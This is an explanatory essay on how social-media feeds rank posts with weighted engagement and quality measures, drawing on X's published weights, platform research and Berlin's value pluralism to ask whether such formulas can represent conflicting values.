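# Proxy objectives for content ranking and whether they can encode plural values

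## What is a proxy objective, and what would it mean for one to hold plural values?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a ranking system optimises in place of what is actually wanted. Social networks, video sites and news apps hold far more items than anyone could look through, so software puts the items in order, and it needs a number to rank them by. The company behind the service may want its users to be well informed, amused or in touch with their friends. These goals have no ready-made measure, so the software ranks by clicks, minutes watched and survey answers instead.

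In their survey *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and other researchers from universities and platforms write that most metrics are proxies in this sense. One of their examples is dwell time, the seconds a person spends on an item. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats dwell time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate their satisfaction.

That gap would be a problem even if everyone wanted the same thing from a feed, but people weigh frankness, courtesy, news and peace of mind differently, and one person may want two things that no single feed can provide at once. Stray and colleagues give the example of free expression and safety, which are in tension because some users will feel threatened if others can post anything they like.

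### How a feed is built

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its For You feed. According to the documentation (X, 2026), the software first gathers candidate posts. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network for posts that match the user's past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

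A machine-learning model next estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this particular user is to take each of a list of actions: like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, mute its author, report it. The value function turns these predictions into one score per post. In X's case it is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The same basic form is typical across the industry, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The full formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

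X released its working ranking weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action. Some people thought the weights multiplied counts and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. For example, if the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post and a 0.02% chance that they will report it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.047.

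The model learns the probabilities from data, but the weights are in a configuration file that staff can and do change. Mick, a user who follows each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

The sum does not fully determine the order of posts. X's model scores each post without reference to the others, so the scores alone cannot stop one prolific author from filling the screen. Variety, as Stray and colleagues point out, is a property of a set of items, so a system that scores items one at a time has to add it some other way, and X does this after scoring. On JOPR's reading, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The software can also lift one little-seen post,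 by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a last step lowers the scores of posts that are too similar to each other. Out of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain. Checks for spam, violence and the like remove some of those, and the user gets 35.

Facebook's feed works similarly. Meta says it starts with the available posts from friends, groups and pages the user has chosen, feeds thousands of signals about them into more than 100 prediction models, and ranks the posts by a "relevance score". It then adds recommended posts from elsewhere, and after that advertisements. Meta also predicts whether a user would call a post "worth your time", and whether the post is problematic and should be ranked lower.

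### What the numbers measure

Cunningham and colleagues sort the measures that platforms use into six classes.

| Signal | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | Daily or monthly active users |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for the item itself, the same for every viewer | Toxicity score, spam score |
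| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about their own attitudes and life | Satisfaction, wellbeing |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely people are to judge a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

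Retention and user-level surveys describe a person over days or months, so they have no value for a single post and cannot go directly into the sum. Platforms instead use them as company goals or to check whether a change to the formula helped. Item-level surveys can go into the sum, but very few users answer them, so platforms train a model to predict each user's answer and use the prediction in the ranking. The prediction is a proxy for the survey answer, which is itself a proxy for the user's considered opinion. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a weak correlation with the real answers, about 0.2.

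### Value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Its best-known advocate, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, contrasted it with what he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, a monist holds that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that some dependable method leads to it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin thought this false of ethics, where mercy can conflict with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when everyone understands the values involved. In the lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he said that some among the "Great Goods cannot live together" and that a world where all good things coexist is incoherent as well as out of reach.

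Berlin added that values can be incommensurable, meaning that there is no "common currency" for saying how much of one is worth how much of another in the abstract, and no rule that always puts one value first.

Pluralism differs from relativism because a pluralist need not treat every outlook as equally good. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, stresses that pluralism keeps rational limits on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist feed could therefore rank a call to violence very low and still be pluralist.

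The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) draws a distinction that matters more for ranking. Foundational pluralism holds that there are many values at the most basic level, while a milder kind holds that many things are valuable because each contributes to one deeper good. If a platform's value function has sixty terms, but staff tune all sixty weights to whatever brings users back most often, the platform is pluralist in at most the milder sense, because every term serves the same goal. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues argue in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* that feeds already embed values, and that the prevailing ones concern the individual user: personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation.

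One philosophical objection to any value function is that its weights act as exchange rates between values, and Berlin denied that values have such rates. The objection is a good one, but it is limited, because even a pluralist has to put some post first. As Berlin put it, "We are doomed to choose". He also thought that people could balance claims and reach compromises if they looked closely at the particular case. A fixed weight does this badly, since it applies the same rate to a joke and to a report of a massacre. Weights that vary with context do somewhat better, and platforms already use some. JOPR found that X raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. How far a sum can represent conflicting values is also a mathematical question, separate from Berlin's.

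The sum does not represent what is lost in a choice. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker, whom the encyclopedia's entry on pluralism discusses, argued that a person can choose rightly and still have good reason to regret what they gave up. That regret would be odd if the two options differed only in how much of a single good they offered. When a post drops to fortieth place, its score does not show what was valuable about it.

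### Whose values conflict

Berlin wrote that values can clash within one person, between "you and me", and between groups or whole cultures. Each kind of clash takes a different form in a ranking system.

A single person's behaviour and judgement may favour different posts. A reader may want to know what is happening in a war and also want to sleep at night. Her clicks record the first wish better than the second, and a ranking that averages the two may satisfy neither.

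Personalisation is the natural remedy when different people's values conflict. In Berlin's example, one person believes in always telling the truth and another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful. A platform can give them different feeds, but not different comments under the same post, and the post's author also has a stake in the matter.

Conflict between groups is harder because opinions differ by group, so an average consistently favours the larger one. Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to a majority and 20 to a minority. If 8 of the 80 and 18 of the 20 find a post insulting, 26% of the raters object. The figure would be about the same if a quarter of each group objected, so it does not show that nearly the whole minority finds the post insulting. Separate feeds do not solve this either. Bernstein and colleagues cite the political theorist Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalised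 groups lack equal access to public debate and have to form publics of their own. Ranking by engagement may help members of such a group find each other, but it may also make them easier to harass.

A platform might care about the last two kinds of conflict without accepting Berlin's philosophy, because people can tolerate each other's values while believing that there is only one fundamental value.

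### Four tests

Every ranking favors some values over others, so the useful questions are how it chooses between them and what happens to the values it doesn't favor. Four tests make these questions more specific.

1. Several values affect the order. A term in the formula is not enough. X's August code included a prediction of whether the user would dwell on a post at all, with a weight of 0.0, so it changed nothing. Terms that all serve the same end do not count as several values either.
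2. Someone sets the trade-off openly. Any formula with two measures in it contains a rate of exchange between them. The test is whether a person chose that rate and can state it, so that others can dispute it. Bernstein and colleagues think that explicit levers would let users, researchers and civil society argue over which values belong in a feed.
3. Minority values keep some exposure. When a few thousand posts compete for 35 places, a small difference in score can decide whether a user sees a post at all. X's reserved slot for little-known authors is a device of this type, although it goes by follower counts and takes no account of viewpoint.
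4. Disagreement and uncertainty stay visible. A middling score can mean that everybody felt lukewarm, that half the audience loved the post and half hated it, or that the model had little to go on. Somewhere in the system, or on the screen, those cases should look different.

A feed can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, X made its feed much more open by publishing its weights, but this does not determine whether an unpopular view ever reaches anyone.

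### A feed of three posts

A toy example illustrates the tests. Post A is angry first-hand testimony, with a predicted engagement of 0.6 and a toxicity score of 0.7. Post B is a photo of a pet, with scores of 0.5 and 0.0. Post C is a calm argument for an unpopular view, with scores of 0.2 and 0.1. The value function is engagement minus *w* times toxicity, and the platform chooses *w*.

| Post | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
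|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry testimony | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| B, pet photo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C, calm unpopular case | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Order | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, C, A |

The testimony falls from first place to last as *w* rises. The pet photo overtakes it once *w* passes 1/7, and C overtakes it once *w* passes 2/3. Two values now affect the order and the trade-off between them is visible, so the formula does fairly well on the first two tests.

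C never ranks first at any *w*, because B, the pet photo, has more engagement and less toxicity. Any formula that rewards engagement and penalises toxicity will rank B above C. If the screen has room for two posts, B always gets a place, and the testimony and the unpopular argument compete for the other. C gets that place only when the penalty is heavy enough to push A's score below C's, even though the penalty lowers C's score too.

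The formula also fails the fourth test. At *w* = 0.5 the testimony scores 0.25, the same as a dull post that offends nobody and has an engagement score of 0.25. The testimony's toxicity score of 0.7 also implies that a fair share of readers would not object to it, and their view only makes the deduction smaller.

C offers an argument that its readers may not have met before, and neither number measures that. Suppose the platform asked users whether a post had given them something new to think about, and predicted answers of 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C. Adding these predictions at full weight, with *w* at 0.5, gives scores of 0.95 for C, 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, which reverses the previous order.

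## How do platforms choose the measures they rank by?

In the toy feed, adding one survey question moved a calm argument for an unpopular view from last place to first. At a real company, staff have to decide whether to include a measure like that in the ranking formula and how much weight to give it. They mostly decide by experiment, changing the ranking for a random group of users and tracking whether those users keep coming back.

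### Four levels of objective

People often say that platforms "maximise engagement", but a company can maximise a number in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Whether the company, or a large team, is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
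| Holdback objective | Whether a team's work over 6 to 12 months has helped, compared with users who never got the new features | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release one change, after a test of a week or two | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function objective | Where each post goes in the feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

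An invented example shows how the levels fit together. Engineers at a video site want to raise the weight on predicted comments in the value function. They try the new weight on 1% of users for two weeks and release it if views go up. For the next year, a small holdout group keeps the old version, and the company judges the team by whether other users visit on more days than the holdout group. The directors look only at total daily users.

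A two-week test can be misleading about the long-term effects of a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid in style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. In both cases a short launch test would probably have favoured the version that did worse in the long run.

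Companies use short tests anyway because they cannot wait two years to decide on every change. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) adds that companies often give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easy to measure. Cunningham, also the lead author of the workshop paper, used to work at Facebook and bases some of what he reports on his own experience.

### Why engagement stands in for retention

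According to Cunningham, platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more daily users. He points out that most listed platforms report only one non-financial number each quarter, the number of active users, and that he knows of none that reports total engagement. He quotes Netflix engineers, who explained in 2015 that they judged new algorithms by viewing time and cancellations because more viewing was associated with better retention.

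Cunningham uses "retentiveness" to mean the effect that seeing a single post has on whether the user returns in the long run. Platforms can't observe this effect directly, so they infer from experiments which kinds of post have more of it, and then rank by something they can predict.

The main evidence that engagement is a good substitute comes from experiments with chronological feeds, which put the newest posts first. Facebook tried a mostly chronological feed in 2018. Time spent on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a larger, three-month experiment in 2020, chronological feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a small group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking usually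 increases daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by at least 10%.

These experiments show that a ranked feed holds people's attention better than an unranked one. They are weaker evidence about ranking by engagement in particular, because the ordinary feeds also used quality scores and many other terms, while most of the chronological feeds kept some filters and variety rules. The published figures also mostly measure time or views, and neither the 2018 nor the 2020 results include daily active users. The evidence on retention itself comes from Cunningham's own range and from staff at several platforms, who told the workshop that people on chronological feeds came back substantially less over months or years.

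The experiments also measured only the people reading the feed. One user's comment gives other users something to read, so engagement helps to retain them too. Cunningham writes that platforms will therefore generally accept slightly lower retention in an experiment if engagement rises enough.

### Six observations about what platforms rank

Cunningham sums up the behaviour of the large platforms in six observations:

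1. Platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement.
2. They do this because it raises retention.
3. Engaging content is often of low quality, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines. It tends to drive users away over time, so platforms add quality scores to the formula.
4. Sensitive content is often engaging too, but removing it tends to hurt retention. Cunningham uses this label for nudity, bad language, abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics.
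5. When platforms ask users directly, many are fairly positive about sensitive content.
6. Platforms want less sensitive content, but they don't want people to see them removing it, so they use indirect measures.

A company that cares only about retention has a reason to demote low-quality content such as clickbait, because users who fall for it are disappointed and eventually leave. It has no such reason to demote sensitive content, such as abuse, that its users enjoy reading.

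The evidence for the fourth observation is weaker than for the third. Cunningham doubts the one academic study he cites for it, and his table of how content properties correlate gives the link between sensitivity and retention as zero, not positive. The safer reading is that removing sensitive content does not usually help retention.

### How much weight a measure earns

Cunningham also gives a formula for the case where a platform has two measures, engagement and quality, and wants to predict retentiveness as well as it can:

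predicted r = [(ρe − γρq)e + (ρq − γρe)q] / (1 − γ²)

Here *e* is a post's predicted engagement, *q* its predicted quality and *r* its retentiveness. ρe is the correlation between engagement and retentiveness, ρq between quality and retentiveness, and γ between engagement and quality. The formula is an ordinary regression of *r* on *e* and *q*. It assumes that the three are jointly normal and that each is measured in standard deviations from its average.

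Suppose ρe is 0.5 and ρq is 0.2, so that both measures correlate with retention, but engagement does so more strongly. The weights then depend on the correlation between engagement and quality.

| γ | Weight on engagement | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| +0.3 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| +0.4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Quality improves retention equally in every row, yet its weight falls from 0.38 to zero. When γ is negative, low-quality posts tend to get more clicks, and the quality score helps the platform identify which clicks to discount. When γ is positive, high-quality posts already get more engagement, so the quality score adds little to the prediction, and at 0.4 it adds nothing. If γ were higher still, the weight on quality would be negative, and the formula would penalise high-quality posts even though they bring people back more often than low-quality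 ones.

The weights also determine how much lost quality a gain in engagement can offset. One unit of engagement makes up for 1.6 units of quality when γ is −0.3, and for 8.8 units when γ is +0.3. These rates come from a regression and depend only on how well each measure predicts return visits, so a platform can end up with them even if nobody at the company believes quality matters so little.

Under this rule, a value gets weight only if measuring it helps predict retention. In the toy feed, the platform asked users whether a post had given them something new to think about. If the answers didn't improve predictions of return visits beyond what the other measures allowed, the question would get a weight of zero, however many users thought new ideas were important. The unpopular argument would then go back to last place.

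Platforms cannot apply the rule so exactly. Finding the best weights by experiment would take many large, long tests, so a company can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Estimates from users' past behaviour are more precise but biased, because people who comment a lot differ from others in ways the data do not show. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreement among platforms on how to solve this.

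Even γ is hard to measure. A ranked feed rarely shows posts that are both unengaging and low in quality, so the correlation between engagement and quality is lower among the posts people see than among all posts. A platform that did not correct for this would set γ too negative and give quality more weight than retention justifies.

Staff therefore rely partly on rules of thumb. Participants in the workshop thought that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions were better signs of retention, such as bookmarking or writing a long comment rather than a short one. Companies also set guardrails, limits that a team's changes must not cross. A strict guardrail would protect a value however much engagement a breach would gain. In Cunningham's experience, though, guardrails are always flexible, and he thinks a fixed rate of trade-off between measures describes companies well enough for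 the small changes that teams usually make.

### Indirect reasons

The regression leaves out values that a platform holds for reasons other than retention. Cunningham is clear that platforms have such values, since they put substantial penalties on sensitive content even though this lowers engagement and retention and requires staff. Some of the people who make these decisions feel a moral duty not to spread harmful material. Platforms also have to deal with advertisers, app stores, regulators, journalists and their own employees.

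Platforms dislike appearing to judge content. In Cunningham's words, they "want a garden with no weeds but they also wish to have clean ...". He traces Facebook's caution to 2016, when critics attacked the company for using human judgement to decide which topics were "trending". Facebook then shut down many projects that relied on human judgement. In 2020, managers told engineers working on the News Feed to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to speak only of what users preferred. People inside the platforms also genuinely disagreed about whether to score posts for quality. Some engineers argued that doing so was paternalistic and that users reveal what they want by what they engage with.

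Platforms often target sensitive content indirectly, through something that correlates with it. For example, they may demote posts that spread in a pattern typical of hate speech or misinformation. Cunningham finds this odd, because the company could instead use the pattern as one input to a hate-speech classifier and demote the posts that the classifier flags. That would be more accurate, but the company would have to admit that it was judging content. The indirect method also demotes harmless posts that happen to spread in the same way.

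The wording of definitions can serve the same purpose. In an influential definition, Jigsaw, a group within Google, calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. Cunningham observes that the condition about leaving lets a platform describe a rule against rudeness as if it served only the users who would otherwise leave.

A platform that ranks by its users' survey answers still chooses the question, even if it can say that it is only following those answers. Cunningham reports that platforms often try several wordings, compare the answers with their internal measures of quality and sensitivity, and use the results to choose a wording. He says this is why platforms ask awkward questions, such as whether a post is "good for the world", which Facebook asked in 2020. According to an internal Facebook document from that year,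 the question was meant to support models for demoting posts.

The workshop paper gives the same account of how Facebook chose the question, but it cites Cunningham, so it is not independent evidence. The general practice is better supported, because several platforms said at the workshop that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. The paper acknowledges that a platform can use this method to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention".

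The choice of survey question matters because people can rate the same post differently depending on what they are asked. Participants in the workshop had often found significant gaps between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time. A company that wanted less misinformation would therefore have a reason to drop those questions, while one that wanted people to spend more time on its site might keep them.

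Platforms can reasonably check a survey against another measure, and some survey questions do seem to improve both retention and quality. But if a platform keeps the wording that agrees best with its own classifier, the answers are poor evidence that users share the platform's values. Someone at the company has chosen the trade-off, but the company leaves that person out of its public explanation, which makes the choice hard for outsiders to dispute.

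### How the measures have changed

In one of the best-known changes of metric, YouTube began in 2012 to rank recommendations by watch time as well as clicks. Until then it had aimed at views, which rewarded videos with tempting titles and thumbnails whether or not anyone went on to watch them. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported a long-term rise in retention. Watch time is still a form of engagement, so YouTube had replaced a poor proxy for retention with a better one without changing the goal. By 2019 it was also using predicted survey answers.

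In 2018 Facebook adopted Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a weighted total of actions such as comments, reactions and reshares, to favour exchanges between people over passive viewing. The formula counted actions and could not measure whether they were meaningful, so an angry exchange of comments between strangers could also raise the total. In a holdback test that year, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Facebook also tested whether users found the feed relevant and whether it showed the people who mattered to them, but those effects were barely significant or not significant, even with large samples.

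Facebook's analysts also used MSI to judge experiments. When they tested the mostly chronological feed in 2018, MSI fell by about 20%. That result is weak evidence about whether the ranked feed was better for people, since Facebook had built it to raise MSI.

In 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments or shares to move political posts up the feed. Internal analyses, which later leaked, had shown that highly engaging posts about politics and health tended to be of low quality. Two other platforms at the workshop had also modified their rankings for politics and health. Facebook had accepted that a comment is a worse sign of value under a political post than elsewhere. But its statement, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, describes only removing weight from these predictions, without naming a measure of good political discussion to replace them.

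### What X and Meta disclose

Outsiders can follow X's choices more closely than those of most platforms because the company has published its ranking code several times, including in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relays an early reading of the weights in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, in which a like counts half as much as a repost, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answers 75 times as much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* warned that platforms change such weights frequently, so a published table is useful only while the company keeps it up to date.

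X began its current series of source code releases in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes a promise by X's owner, Elon Musk, to republish the code every four weeks with notes on the changes. *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* (Çelebi, 2026) reports researchers' criticism of the January version. The documentation X issued in May gave the formula but not the values of the weights.

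X released the values in August. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow and 5 for a reply. The weight on replies dropped from 27 times the weight on reposts to 5 times, while a like still had half the weight of a repost. Replies may not matter less by the same proportion, because X has also replaced the model that makes the predictions. Hutchinson concludes from the weights that X mainly wants people to share posts. He may be right, but copying a link is a rare action and would need a large weight in any case.

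In October, Musk announced that X was also developing models to better predict how long a user looks at a post and to identify posts people read from beginning to end (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*; IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). This resembles YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time. According to IBTimes UK, X did not explain how it would introduce the changes or how much the new measures would count relative to likes, replies and reposts.

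In the August code that JOPR examined, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so ten seconds would add 0.04 to a post's score, slightly less than a 1% chance of a reply would add. Better predictions could increase the influence of viewing time even if that weight stayed the same. Cunningham explains that when a model improves, its average prediction stays the same but its predictions spread out. A model that predicts about ten seconds for every post hardly affects the order, but it affects the order much more if it correctly predicts two seconds for one post and sixty for another.

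X is also adjusting the measures that authors have learned to exploit. In the December release, Mick found that the software checks for labels on posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, the software ignores predicted replies when ranking a post with that label. The public code is missing one switch, so Mick could not confirm the rule was in force. He also found a new prediction of whether a user will finish a video, which has a weight of zero for now.

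X's May documentation contains no company goal or test results that would explain the weights in the value function. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said in August that the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code, as reported by Pensler in *Auf GitHub*. People can now object that 5 is too much for a reply, but the reasons for choosing 5 are harder to dispute. JOPR did find reasons for some choices: one change to the weights was fully documented, and a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections had the relevant law quoted above it. According to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, the role of X's Grok AI model in prioritising posts also remains unclear. X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system and that the model learns what is relevant from each user's past engagement. The weights therefore show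 how much a predicted reply counts, but not why the model predicts one.

Meta discloses less about the formula and more about its purpose. It says the overall goal is to make Facebook valuable to people in the long term, which Cunningham would call retention. It gives no numerical weights, but it groups its predictions by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The group it uses most includes predictions of clicks, shares, viewing time and how many further comments a post would attract if the user commented on it or shared it. The next group includes predictions of whether the user would find the post "worth your time" or a news article informative.

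Meta also weights each prediction differently for different people. A like may be a strong sign of value for one user, while time spent reading may be more useful for someone who never presses the button. This adapts the formula to how people show interest, but not to their views on what a feed should be for.

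## What does ranking by engagement reward, and what does it miss?

A platform that ranks by engagement treats a click, a reply or a minute of viewing as a sign that the user wanted the post. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those people report when asked "stated". Which one a platform uses matters because the two can disagree. On Twitter in 2023, they agreed only weakly overall, and for political posts they pointed in opposite directions.

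### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read these roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the opposing side and how the tweet made them feel about their own side (the in-group) and the other (the out-group).

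The chronological tweets serve as a baseline that reflects whom people choose to follow. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but a feed might also be angry because people follow angry authors. The table gives the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

| What participants rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
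|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about the in-group | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
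| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Although ranking keeps people on Twitter for longer, users barely preferred the ranked tweets when asked, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. Readers also felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey, when they read ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since a company that tests for retention should end up promoting whatever puts people in a good mood.

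These are reactions to single tweets moments after reading them, and they may not last. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

The result fits earlier research on sharing. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that animosity toward the other side was linked to engagement on both Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 election. Their evidence was correlational, and they could not tell who was sharing or how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. According to *Troll and divide*, a 2022 study of the language of online trolls, people are far more likely to share political content within their own side than across sides. Many shares may therefore reflect one side's enthusiasm.

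Ranking can also favour agreement. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* that Twitter amplified tweets from far-left accounts by about 22% for the far-left participants who followed them. This estimate is based on only 51 such participants, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

### One person with two preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, with behaviour a mixture of what the two want. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

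In the model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive self and she goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. After each item there is a probability *q* that her reflective self is still interested, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Until then each item is worth *v* on average. Every item also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. This gives two formulas:

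expected value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit when the user is still interested. The second covers the part when she has had enough but impulse keeps her scrolling, which makes the visit longer and less valuable. If the expected value of a visit is negative, her reflective self never opens the app.

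Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Almost unbearably moreish | 0.80 | 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more so | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

She views nine items per visit on both the second and third feeds, but a visit to the third is worth three times as much to her. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the two feeds apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until she is viewing fifteen items and gaining nothing. Beyond that point she quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement always gives the user zero value.

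The platform would not learn of the problem from retention in time, because a user keeps visiting as long as a visit is worth more than nothing to her. On a real platform with many users, those with better things to do would leave earlier, so retention would decline more gradually. The platform still could not infer from a loyal user's return how much she had gained.

The platform in this model isn't greedy. It wants only to make its users happy and goes wrong because it misreads what they do.

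When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the most engaging feed is also close to the best one for the user. Engagement can be a poor guide even when impulse plays no part. For example, a long series of instructional videos holds a viewer longer than one short video that would have answered the question. Some moreish content is also more enjoyable on reflection, so the best feed includes some of it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which case applies. If reported satisfaction rises with visit length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

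The model treats the reflective self as the true one and assumes it cares about a single quantity, so it cannot represent someone whose considered wishes conflict, like the reader who wants both war news and sleep. It also includes only the user, so it misses the harm that a post she enjoys on reflection may do to someone else.

### Which actions fit people's values

Some forms of engagement match people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They asked participants about 19 values from a standard psychological scheme, including caring, tradition and concern for nature, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts.

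People tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans. X's ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society over posts about caring for others.

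Epstein and colleagues then looked at what people did in the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well in both parties, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely correlated with users' values (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). People often reply to posts because they object to them. If the ranking treats a reply as interest, it will show them similar posts, and they may reply again.

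This loop is a plausible explanation, but no one has tested it by experiment, and the data on personal engagement came from only 961 actions by 149 people. Still, the finding is relevant to X's weights, which count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like. A platform could bring its feed closer to users' values by giving likes more weight than replies, while still ranking by engagement. That would mean fewer arguments, including worthwhile ones, because people also use replies to answer posts they think are wrong.

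### Asking people what they want

Milli and colleagues used their survey to build a third feed for each participant. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the twenty or so, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier. It was also less partisan and had fewer tweets attacking a political opponent.

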